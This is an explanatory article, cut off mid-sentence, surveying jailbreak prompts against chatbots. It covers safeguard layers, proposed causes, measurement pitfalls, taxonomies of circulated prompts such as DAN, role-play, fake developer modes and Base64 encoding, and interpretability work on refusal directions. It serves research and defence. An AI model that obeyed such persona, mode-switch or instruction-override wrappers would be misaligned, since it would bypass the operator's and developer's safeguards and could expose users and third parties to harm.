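# Common patterns in jailbreak prompts and why safety filters miss them

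## What a jailbreak prompt is and what it has to get past

A jailbreak prompt is text written to make a chatbot answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. Developers train these models to decline certain requests, and the companies that offer them to the public usually add their own checks. A jailbreak prompt changes only the text sent to the chatbot and leaves the training and checks as they are.

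Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 1,405 such prompts from forums, chat servers and prompt websites. In their example, the model refuses a dangerous question when it is asked alone but answers it in detail when the prompt surrounds it. Prompts shared this way are circulated prompts, and the reusable text around the request is the wrapper.

Prompt injection is a different attack, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, often harming the user. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about language models, complained that people keep using the term when they mean jailbreaking. Official terminology does little to clear up this confusion, because NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also recognises a "direct" prompt injection, in which the user supplies instructions that override the operator's.

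A search program assembles machine-optimised strings by trial and error, and the result is usually gibberish. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, calls this "nonsensical text". Circulated prompts look less odd because they are mostly ordinary prose, and *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) gives that fluency as the reason standard detection methods struggle with them.

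### Goal and framing

A museum of stage magic might have a chatbot that must never explain how the vanishing cabinet works. If a visitor asks directly, the chatbot declines. The visitor might then ask for a bedtime story in which a retired magician shows an apprentice around the cabinet, panel by panel, or claim to be the carpenter who has to repair it before tonight's show.

The visitor's goal is always to learn how the cabinet works. Only the framing changes, meaning the role, story, reason or tone around the goal. Farzam and colleagues take this distinction from psychology, where people judge a treatment differently when they hear "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality". A chatbot that refuses a request may answer it under a new framing, even though the goal is the same.

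Another visitor may want a story about a retired magician and have no interest in the cabinet. The framing is therefore poor evidence of the goal, and a museum that blocked every story about magicians would mostly block children's harmless requests. Blocking or refusing a harmless request is a false refusal, and every safeguard risks causing some.

### The safeguards, in the order a message meets them

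The museum's rule is a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before the user's message. Suppose the museum also has all the safeguards a large provider might run, and that the developer has trained the model to keep this secret.

The visitor's message first reaches an input filter, which is separate from the chatbot's model. It may be a keyword filter, which looks for listed words, phrases or known prompt templates, or an intent classifier, a trained model that judges whether the text seeks something harmful. Either one runs before the chatbot replies, so it has to predict from the request alone whether the bedtime story will describe every hinge or only the applause.

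A jailbreak prompt must next get past the model's own refusal training. Developers typically have people rate or compare replies and then adjust the model towards the preferred ones, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes a refusal the likely continuation after certain kinds of text, rather than giving the model a list of forbidden topics to look up. The model has more information than a simple filter because it processes the system prompt and the whole conversation, but it cannot check whether what users say about themselves is true. Refusal is also only likely, not guaranteed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, a hundred times each without a jailbreak. For half of the requests, a reply picked from the hundred passed the study's stricter automatic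 judge as a real answer.

If the model does answer, an output filter reads the reply. This is in some ways the best place to check, because any harmful information has to appear in the reply, even if the prompt disguised the request as fiction. But a filter that receives only the reply does not know what the user asked for, and the reply may spread the information across twenty lines of dialogue or put it in code. NIST warns that such filters can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard.

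The last safeguard is account review. Providers keep logs, and staff or software can search them for patterns that no single message shows, such as one user presenting the same request in thirty different ways in an afternoon. The provider can then ban the account or fix the weakness, but it cannot take back an answer the user has already read.

### Two proposed causes

A change of framing can work even on a model trained to refuse. Most later work on why this happens starts from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two causes.

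They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. These goals usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict. Suppose the visitor also tells the model to be cheerful and to leave out apologies and disclaimers. These rules do not mention the cabinet, and instruction training rewards obeying harmless rules of style. But they rule out the phrases that normally begin a refusal, so the reply is more likely to start as an answer. Once it does, the model's training in predicting text favours continuing the answer, because ordinary text seldom reverses itself mid-paragraph.

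Wei and colleagues tested prompts with rules that suppress refusal on GPT-4, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own adversarial testing. They labelled the replies by hand as refusals, on-topic answers or unclear. GPT-4 answered eight of the requests (25%) under these rules and none when the rules were inverted to invite apologies. A related attack, which dictated the opening words of the reply, worked on seven requests (22%) with an eager opening and two (6%) with a plain "Hello!". Because the sample is small, the first comparison is only some evidence that the wording matters, and the second is weaker evidence.

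The other cause is mismatched generalisation, which means that safety training covers fewer kinds of text than the model understands. A model learns language from a large and varied body of writing, but the examples that teach it to refuse are far fewer and more alike. As a result, it can read and act on some kinds of text that it has never learned to refuse. The clearest example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it could not follow the encoding well enough to comply.

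Wei and colleagues therefore argued that bigger models would not solve the problem, because each new ability is one more thing for safety training to cover. The conflict between objectives also remains as models grow, since the standard method of safety training penalises a model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. They concluded that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect, because a filter that cannot read Base64, for example, cannot flag a request written in it.

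Training a model against one known jailbreak pattern still left it vulnerable to others. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play, refused every role-play attack in the study. It also refused a harmless control request placed in the same role-play prompts. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other attacks worked.

These models date from early 2023, and the percentages are of historical interest now. The hypothesis had only what its authors called "indirect confirmation", because they could not inspect the training of closed models. Later writers have mostly used it to classify attacks. NIST sorts hand-written jailbreaks under the two headings and puts role-play under competing objectives. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) uses them as test categories, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*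 (2026) still divides attacks this way. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps both and adds two more groups, for adversarial robustness and for mixed attacks. It also changes the meaning of the mismatch from unfamiliar kinds of text to unsafe subject matter that the safety data left out.

The explanation's wide use as a set of headings is not evidence that it is right. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of unfinished prompts, comes closer to testing it. Safety tuning on a few categories of text left the model more vulnerable on most of the categories not used in the tuning, which is roughly what mismatched generalisation would predict. The study also found that refusal conflicted with the model's tendency to continue a text coherently, which looks much like competing objectives.

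In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) restate the difficulty as a failure of safety to carry over between inputs that mean the same thing. This is narrower than explaining all jailbreaks and easier to test, because a model that refuses the plain question about the cabinet should also refuse the same question in any other arrangement.

### Attack success rate

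Claims about how well a jailbreak prompt works are nearly always stated as an attack success rate, which is successes divided by attempts. If a visitor makes twenty attempts on the museum's chatbot and five get it to reveal the secret, the rate is 25%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) defines the rate as jailbroken conversations divided by all conversations. The hard part of calculating it is deciding what to count.

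A jailbreak test needs questions that the model's policy forbids it to answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 "harmful" questions. Attack success rates on these questions ranged from 31% to 52% across the tested models, even without a jailbreak. Some of the questions asked for tips on adult dating apps or how the paid plans of adult websites work. No reasonable reading of the providers' policies forbids answering these, so answers to them should not count as successful jailbreaks. The researchers judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten questions on political activities.

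The reported success rate also depends on the number of tries. Many studies score a goal as reached if any one of many replies succeeds. If a single try works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1%, that is about 60% over 90 tries and 98% over 392. The figure of 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued. The study reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it sampled 392 replies per request for its own method and one for the rival.

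The scoring method matters at least as much. Early studies counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three open models with that method and two others. Translating the request into a language with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time by phrase-matching, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. They then read one model's replies and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor answering it.

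The stricter judge is not necessarily the more accurate one, though. An attack built on nested fiction scored 0% with a trained classifier and 37.3% with the language-model judge, and without human labels for each reply, there is no way to tell which score was closer to the truth. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges against human labels. The best judge matched the human labels on 92.3% of replies in a set of 400. On a harder set with no outright refusals, more than a third of the successes reported by one widely used judging method were failures according to the human labels.

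Errors of this kind may not cancel out. If a judge recognises a share T of the real successes and wrongly passes a share F of the failures, a true success rate of a will appear on average as T × a + F × (1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two chatbots both have a true rate of 50% and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. For the first chatbot, T is 76% and F is 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, T is 90% and F is 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Only checking the judge against human labels separately for each chatbot would reveal the error, and they found that jailbreaking studies rarely do this.

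## What collections of circulated prompts contain

Much of the research on circulated prompts draws on a collection that Shen and colleagues built from ChatGPT's first year. They gathered 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, of which 1,405, or about 9%, were jailbreak prompts. The rest were ordinary prompts, so the researchers could compare jailbreak prompts with what people in the same places were writing at the same time.

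### Where the 1,405 prompts came from

The 14 sources were three sections of the forum site Reddit, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites where people publish prompts, and two existing datasets. Of the jailbreak prompts, 509 came from the websites, including 405 from FlowGPT. Another 469 came from Discord, 425 from Reddit and two from the datasets.

The researchers mostly relied on posters' tags, such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass", to identify jailbreak prompts, and included every prompt from places devoted to jailbreaking. As a check, three people independently sorted a random sample of 200 jailbreak and 200 ordinary prompts. Their agreement was almost perfect, at 0.925 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is good evidence that people can recognise a jailbreak prompt, but the score does not measure how often the three agreed with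 the posters' tags.

The search also favored ChatGPT, because the researchers looked for forums and servers that mentioned it. On FlowGPT, where uploaders must name the model a prompt is for, about 90% of the jailbreak prompts were for GPT-3.5 and under 3% for GPT-4. The researchers found the Discord servers through a public directory, so prompts shared in unlisted groups are missing.

### The 131 communities

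People copy each other's prompts and change a few lines, so the 1,405 prompts were not all written independently. To find the copies, Shen and colleagues used edit distance, which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. They converted the distance between every pair of prompts into a similarity score and linked any two that scored above 0.5. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to find groups of prompts with many links among themselves and few to the rest. This produced 131 groups, which they called communities.

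Edit distance measures only shared wording. If two visitors to the museum each write a story about a retired magician, their prompts will probably be placed in different communities. If someone copies one of those stories and changes the magician to a plumber, the copy will be placed in the same community as the original. The 131 communities are therefore groups of similarly worded prompts, and the number of different ideas behind them could be much smaller.

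About nine in ten communities had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small communities appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues read the prompts in the 11 largest communities and named each one.

The oldest and most widespread community is Basic, which contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants. The prompt tells the model to act as DAN, short for "do anything now", and repeats that DAN has no rules to follow. Prompts in the Advanced community average 934 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 426 for Basic, because they combine several tactics. They tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, claim that it is running in a special developer mode, suggest that its knowledge is out of date, and require it to make up an answer if it has none.

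Guidelines prompts replace the company's instructions with a new set. Opposite prompts ask for two voices, one that answers normally and one that contradicts it. Virtualization prompts set up a fictional world and put all the other techniques inside it. Narrative prompts ask for the answer as a story. Exception prompts claim that the conversation falls outside the usual ethical rules. Anarchy prompts ask for amoral answers, and Toxic prompts require swearing in every sentence. The remaining two are Fictional and Start Prompt, which uses a distinctive opening to set the model's behaviour.

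Most of these prompts give the model a new identity or new rules before the question, and little of that text depends on the question.

The communities differ more in tone. An automatic toxicity detector flagged over 22% of the replies to Toxic prompts and 0.01% of the replies to Basic ones. They also differ in average prompt length, from 328 to 1,122 tokens, and in how widely they spread. The two most recent, Exception and Narrative, appeared only on FlowGPT.

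Shen and colleagues suggest that the large communities grew because their prompts worked and people passed them on, but their own tests support this only weakly. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 55 prompts from the 11 large communities had an average attack success rate of 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for 129 prompts drawn at random from the small communities. Without a jailbreak prompt, the model answered the same questions 41.0% of the time, largely because they included subjects such as political lobbying that it hardly ever refused. Sixteen of the 129 prompts from small communities succeeded more than 95% of the time. How widely a prompt has spread is therefore a poor guide to how well it works, and a defender who studies only widely shared prompts will miss some of the strongest.

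### Length

Jailbreak prompts in the collection average 555 tokens, about 1.5 times the length of the ordinary ones. They also grew longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards. Writers may have added text to get past each new defence, but three peaks in one year are weak evidence for this.

It is less clear whether the extra length helps. Shen and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between length and success across the prompts they tested (rank correlation 0.156, p = 0.257). *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied 448 circulated prompts and found a significant correlation (rank correlation 0.264, p < 0.001).

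The two results conflict less than they seem to. With only 55 prompts, even a correlation as large as the one Yu and colleagues found would be right at the usual threshold for significance, so the smaller study could easily have missed it. The link they found is also weak. By the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.207, length accounts for about 4% of the variation in success.

Some of that 4% may be due to the kind of prompt rather than its length. In Yu and colleagues' collection, prompts that tell the model to simulate another AI average 434 tokens, while prompts that merely offer an innocent excuse average 47. The simulation prompts succeeded somewhat more often.

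### Who shares them, and where

Shen and colleagues traced the jailbreak prompts to 803 user accounts, 632 of which (79%) shared just one prompt. They concluded that most contributors are amateurs, and noted that the comments under a shared prompt are often about whether it works.

A small core of 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreak prompts for over 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active, a Discord account, refined and posted 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days, and moved on from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those became available.

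Such revisions could make a large difference. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared four versions of the DAN prompt, all dated between 25 February and 6 March 2023. The lowest-numbered version succeeded in 93 of 200 cases and the highest-numbered in all 200. They thought the difference arose because OpenAI had begun to block the earlier wordings.

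The places where people post jailbreak prompts also changed. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together accounted for between 62% and 100% of each month's prompts. From September, websites accounted for more than 75%. Shen and colleagues describe this as a move from online communities to prompt websites, but their prompts from JailbreakChat stop in May 2023 and those from AIPRM in June. The autumn figures therefore show the rise of FlowGPT, the only one of their three websites still contributing, and are weak evidence about websites in general.

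Even so, new prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. Some spread much more slowly, apparently because their posters wanted them to. The Anarchy prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, and their posters had asked others not to share them, to avoid detection.

### Five classifications

Edit distance finds copies but doesn't show what a prompt does. Someone has to read the prompts to determine that, and several groups have done so.

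Liu and colleagues made the first of these classifications, from 78 prompts that they took from JailbreakChat between February and April 2023. Three of them sorted the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an earlier technical report, and then revised the patterns together until they agreed. They ended with ten patterns in three types, and a prompt could belong to several at once:

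- Pretending changes the context of the conversation but still asks the question. It covers playing a character, taking on responsibility for one's own answers, and claiming to run a research experiment.
- Attention shifting changes the task itself, so that the model appears to be continuing a text, reasoning through a puzzle, running a program or translating.
- Privilege escalation claims that the restrictions no longer apply, because the model is now a superior one, is in an administrator's mode or has already been jailbroken.

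Pretending appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts (97%), privilege escalation in 14 and attention shifting in five. Liu and colleagues think pretending is the most common because it is easy. Anyone can write a scene, but a prompt built on a program or a translation requires some knowledge of code or a second language.

Prompts that simulated a jailbreak ranked highest, with a 93.5% success rate, but judging by the number of attempts, only two prompts used this pattern. The success rates for six of the ten patterns are based on one or two prompts each. The rates for playing a character (70 prompts, 87.4%) and for a claimed superior model (10 prompts, 93.3%) are more reliable.

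Yu and colleagues collected prompts from more sources, including JailbreakChat, FlowGPT, Reddit, Discord and GitHub, and dropped those that forum users had voted down. Three researchers each read the prompts and proposed themes, then settled on five categories, which two coders applied with high agreement. Of the 448 prompts, 218 used virtual AI simulation (the model imitates another AI), 141 used role play, 42 used structured response (a required format such as code, another language or a given opening), and 10 used disguised intent (a claim to be testing or joking). The remaining 37 were hybrids.

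Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked at a smaller scale in *JailbreakLens*. They split the prompts of Liu and colleagues into sentences, which three coders sorted into eight components by function. Their counts add up to 1,566 sentences. About 43% describe the character the model is to play, usually as someone free of ethical constraints. Around 15% set the scene, another 15% give actions to perform or rules to follow, and 16% concern the content or form of the reply. Only 80 sentences, or 5%, contain the placeholder for the user's question, so a filter reading the whole prompt has to find the goal in that small share of sentences.

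Another approach is to ask the people who write such prompts. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people active in red-teaming, which means trying to make a model fail in order to learn its weaknesses. They began with the most prominent people in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. Many worked in software or research, and one handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers tagged nearly 27 hours of recordings and derived 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the tags.

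NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* lists five groups of techniques: language, rhetorical, possible worlds, fictionalizing and stratagems. Dolan (2025) explains in *LLM red teamers*, a news article on the study, that the stratagems include asking for the same reply again and changing the setting that controls how random the replies are. A collection of prompts could not have revealed these, because they leave no trace in the text. The interviews are also limited, because they took place in December 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT was only weeks old, and none of the people interviewed expressed any wish to do harm.

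The most recent of the five classifications came out in October 2025. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, merged earlier schemes into seven families and then refined them on new material. Forty-eight master's students in Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva, a small Italian model, and produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian. The researchers labelled each conversation with every technique it contained:

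- Impersonation and fiction appeared in 696 conversations (51%).
- Goal conflict, which corresponds to the competing objectives of Wei and colleagues, appeared in 624 (46%).
- Cognitive overload, which buries the request in a complicated task, appeared in 289 (21%).
- Persuasion appeared in 250 (18%).
- Data poisoning, which feeds the model misleading examples or escalates bit by bit, appeared in 198 (15%).
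- Obfuscation, which disguises the text with codes or odd spelling, appeared in 139 (10%).
- Privilege escalation appeared in 100 (7%).

The conversations come from students working on set tasks rather than from collections of circulated prompts, so the percentages describe what people try when given an assignment and limited time.

### What recurs in them

All five studies include personas and fictional settings, and these are the most common material in each study that counts prompts or conversations. Liu et al., Yu et al. and Giarrusso et al. also describe claims of special access and changes of format, such as code or translation.

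The agreement is real, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent studies would be. Liu and colleagues took all their prompts from JailbreakChat, which was also a source for Yu and colleagues and for Shen and colleagues. Feng and colleagues reused the set that Liu and colleagues had built. Giarrusso and colleagues based their families partly on the earlier categories, so some of the overlap existed before their students wrote anything. Inie and colleagues, whose interviews are the most independent source, note that their categories are comparable to those of Liu and colleagues.

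Some large differences between the counts come from how the studies label prompts. Character role-play covers 70 of the 78 prompts (90%) in one study, while role play covers 141 of 448 (31%) in a study by Yu and colleagues. But Yu and colleagues use a separate category for prompts in which the character is itself an AI. Counting those as role play, as Giarrusso and colleagues do, raises the share to 80%.

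The same caution applies to figures for how often prompts combine devices. Yu and colleagues count 8% of prompts as hybrids. The number of attempts that Liu and colleagues report for each pattern implies 156 pattern labels on 78 prompts, or two per prompt. Giarrusso and colleagues found nearly two families per conversation, excluding conversations with no technique. The 8% figure comes from a scheme that gives each prompt a single category, so a persona with a few rules about the answer probably counts only as a persona. Where coders could apply any number of labels, combinations were normal. A filter that recognises one device, such as a fictional magician, has therefore seldom identified every device in the prompt.

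Emotional appeals are the clearest gap in the early schemes. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues have a category for them, although the "Grandma Trick", in which the model plays the user's grandmother, was famous enough that Feng and colleagues used it as their opening example. Appeals to freedom of speech have no category of their own in either scheme or among the seven families of Giarrusso and colleagues. Their absence is only weak evidence that they are rare, since a coder can easily file a speech about liberty under the persona who delivers it.

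### Whether the 2023 picture still holds

Researchers still use the 2023 prompts. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) combined the collections from Shen and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues with other data. It extended Liu and colleagues' categories by labelling newer prompts, and its list includes a category for prompts that give the model a strong moral argument for breaking its guidelines. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) still takes its list of recurring strategies from Shen and colleagues. This reuse shows that the categories are convenient, but it provides little evidence about what people are posting now.

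Newer data come from *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), which compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations over time and found them no more complex, even in groups devoted to jailbreaking. The paper concludes that users' strategies have stayed static while chatbots' replies have become less toxic, and suggests that human ingenuity may have a ceiling. However, complexity is only an indirect measure of strategy. A story about a magician and an argument about free speech could score the same, so users might have switched from one to the other without changing the study's results. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that circulated prompts have grown steadily more sophisticated since 2023.

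*PrompTrend* (2025) found that Discord accounted for 42.9% of first sightings of prompts. That figure covers where prompts were first seen, not everywhere they were posted. It is therefore consistent with the move to websites if prompts still usually surface on Reddit or Discord before they reach the websites, as Shen and colleagues found.

*PrompTrend* reports success rates of 2.8% for prompts from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub, far lower than those of 2023. These rates can't be compared directly with the 68.5% that Shen and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5, because the models, questions and scoring differ, but the drop is consistent with the decline in toxic replies.

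Old prompts still work on some models. Students in the Rome study used DAN prompts in 22 conversations with Minerva, a small model, and succeeded in seven, more than two years after DAN first appeared. The result doesn't show whether these prompts work on the leading commercial models. Inie told Dolan that specific wordings seldom carry over from one model to another and soon go out of date, while the general strategies have held up well. The evidence from 2025 is mostly consistent with that. The 2023 collections are still a reasonable guide to the kinds of device that jailbreak prompts use, but their percentages describe prompts for ChatGPT in a single year.

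### The recurring parts

The classifications divide the same material differently, so the table lists the parts of a prompt by what each one does, using the example of the museum's chatbot and the secret of the vanishing cabinet. Claims of a special mode count here as justification because they offer a reason why the model's rules would not apply. The figures in the last column cannot be compared across rows, because some refer to prompts and others to sentences or conversations.

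| Part | What it does | In the museum | How often coders found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Tells the model whom to speak as | A retired magician, or an AI that keeps no secrets | 70 of 78 prompts (Liu and colleagues) |
| Setting | Supplies a world or scene in which the question seems normal | A rehearsal backstage, an hour before the show | About 15% of sentences (Feng and colleagues) |
| Justification | Gives a reason why the usual rule does not apply | The visitor claims to be the carpenter, or says that the museum has switched the rule off for a test | Claims of special access in 14 of 78 prompts, research experiments in two (Liu and colleagues) |
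| Emotional pressure | Makes a refusal seem unkind or costly | A child will not sleep until the story explains the trick | Persuasion of every kind, including logic and authority, in 250 of 1,364 conversations (Giarrusso and colleagues) |
| Rules about the answer | Says what the reply must contain or leave out | A cheerful tone and no apologies | About 16% of sentences (Feng and colleagues) |

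## Role-play and fictional framing

Most circulated jailbreak prompts give the model a character to play or a story to tell. Unlike a request encoded in Base64, the harmful request stays in plain language, so the model can read it as easily as the bare question. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, regard these prompts as especially revealing because the surrounding text turns a refusal into an answer even though the request is not disguised.

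### The main forms

The simplest role-play jailbreak gives the model a persona without rules. A visitor tells the museum's chatbot that it is now a retired magician who has left every magicians' society and keeps no secrets, then asks how the vanishing cabinet works. The visitor avoids arguing with the museum's rule against revealing tricks by giving the model a character who never agreed to it. Once the model writes in that character's voice, an answer fits the character better than a refusal does.

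Fictional framing turns a request for information into a request for a story. Suppose a model is supposed to keep the workings of a magician's cabinet secret, and a user asks for a play in which an old magician tells his apprentice how to repair it. Dialogue about a stage trick is harmless in most plays, but if the magician's lines give the position of every panel and hinge, they reveal the secret to the user.

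A prompt can claim that the chatbot is in a special mode without asking it to play a character. For example, the visitor announces that the museum has switched the chatbot to a rehearsal mode, in which it may discuss the tricks freely. This claim comes from the visitor's own message, whereas the museum would make a real change of that kind through the system prompt or the software.

A professional role gives the request a respectable purpose. The visitor asks the chatbot to write as a fire inspector reporting on the cabinet's exits, or claims to be a fire inspector. This form is probably the hardest to tell from honest use, because real fire inspectors ask about exits.

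Developers could train a model to doubt claims about a special mode or a professional role when no evidence supports them. A story makes no factual claim to doubt, so to handle it safely, the model has to consider what a reader could do with the finished text.

### The "Do Anything Now" persona

DAN is the best-known persona without rules. Users were sharing numbered versions of it less than three months after ChatGPT's release. Shen and colleagues report that a subreddit devoted to jailbreaking gained 12,800 members in six months, which put it among the top 5% of subreddits.

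Shen and colleagues found five circulated prompts that succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. On the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023, however, about 71% of the prompts they tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. They inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

The name outlived any particular text, because writers kept "DAN" and changed the wording around it.

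### Why developers train models to play roles

Developers could make these attacks harder by training models never to take on a character, but the models might then refuse harmless role-play too. Claude v1.3, for example, refused a harmless request that was framed as role-play.

People assign models roles for ordinary work. One of the datasets that Shen and colleagues searched contains 166 prompts from ordinary users, which ask the model to act as characters or tools such as an English translator, a storyteller or a Linux terminal. Only two were jailbreak prompts. Companies also assign roles in system prompts, such as "you are the museum's guide". Chowdhury and colleagues note that developers explicitly train some models to play the roles users assign.

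A role can even make a model safer. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that gives models social roles, such as mother or judge, on the theory that a role carries both values and a sense of how to apply them. With DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, the method cut unsafe replies on the WildJailbreak set of jailbreak prompts from 81.4% to 3.6%. The method also uses critics, in assigned roles of their own, to review and refine replies, so the model's role may not account for the whole drop. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that playing a role in itself weakens a model's safeguards. The effect depends on the role and the rest of the prompt.

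### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A persona could prevent a refusal in two ways. It might cause the model to represent the request as harmless, or the model might still represent the request as harmful but not refuse. Researchers can investigate this in open models, whose internal computations anyone can inspect.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which each layer updates. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a direction from the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that removing this direction from a model jailbreaks it without degrading its other abilities. Pushing the hidden states along the direction may make the model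 refuse even harmless requests.

The direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal, because the requests in one group were harmful and the model also refused them. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by looking at harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. They used three open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

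They also compared the last token of the user's request with the last of the few markers that chat software adds after it to end the user's message and open the reply. This final marker is the last thing the model reads before it starts to write. Both positions can carry information about the whole request, but refusal depended heavily on the markers. When the researchers left them out, Llama 3's refusals of harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%. The other two models' refusals fell by smaller amounts.

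At the end of the request, the hidden states grouped mainly by harm. The states for harmful requests that the model answered closely resembled those for harmful requests it refused, and the states for harmless requests it wrongly refused resembled those for other harmless requests. At the last marker, the states instead grouped by whether the model would refuse.

Grouping shows only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the hidden states to see how the replies would change. They added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No", which is also a word of refusal. When the researchers pushed the states along the harm direction, the answers moved towards "Certainly". When they pushed along the refusal direction, the answers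 mostly stayed at "No". If both directions carried the same signal, they would have changed the answers in the same way.

This is good evidence for two separable signals in these models. Zhao and colleagues call the harm signal the model's "belief", but the experiment shows only that the signal controls how the model answers a question about harm.

The harm signal was also hard to train away. When the researchers fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm signal for those requests hardly changed.

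The results for jailbreaks were less uniform. Zhao and colleagues measured the harm signal for complete prompts built from reusable templates that had jailbroken each model. The signal indicated harm for every prompt on both Llama models, but for only 53.5% of prompts on Qwen2. The idea that a wrapper suppresses the refusal without changing the harm signal therefore fits the Llama models better than Qwen2.

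### What role-play did to four open models

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the same separation in role-play jailbreaks. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two published English test sets. For each one, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. At the museum, "list the steps by which the assistant vanishes from the cabinet" might be paired with "list the steps by which a stagehand polishes the cabinet". Without this matching, any average difference between harmful and harmless requests would also include differences in subject and style.

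The researchers put both versions of each request into four wrappers they wrote based on motifs from earlier jailbreak research. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B (the number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters). Without a wrapper, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and test set. With wrappers, average refusal rates ranged from 0% to 10.4%.

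The low end of the first range probably understates how often the models refuse. For three of the models, a program counted refusals by matching phrases, and by its count Gemma refused 52.7% of the plain AdvBench requests. In a separate run on 257 AdvBench requests, a language-model judge classified 98.8% of Gemma's responses as refusals. The two methods gave similar refusal rates for wrapped requests, 4.2% and 4.9%. The wrappers therefore probably affected Gemma more than the headline figures suggest.

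A reply that doesn't refuse may still be evasive or useless, so the separate run also measured how many replies gave concrete harmful help. Across the eight combinations of model and test set, these made up 0% to 35.4% of replies without a wrapper and 67.9% to 97.3% with one.

In the main comparison, the plain requests to the Llama and Qwen models came with a short system message and the wrapped requests didn't, so the wrapper was not the only change. Gemma's format has no place for a system message, and its refusals fell anyway. The separate run handled system messages the same way throughout, and the average refusal rate in three of the models still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%. The missing message therefore can't account for most of the fall in refusals, but it could still have affected the internal measurements on the Llama and Qwen models.

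### Harmfulness retention and refusal transfer

Chowdhury and colleagues use "safety relay" to mean a proposed link through which the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests influences whether it refuses. To study this link, they kept only the pairs whose harmful request the model refused without a wrapper. They divided these into reversed refusals, where the model stopped refusing once the wrapper was added, and retained refusals, where it still refused.

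They then averaged the hidden states in two places, over the tokens of the request and over the markers where the reply begins. In each place they subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Let r be this difference for plain requests and δ the same difference for wrapped requests. Their score compares the two:

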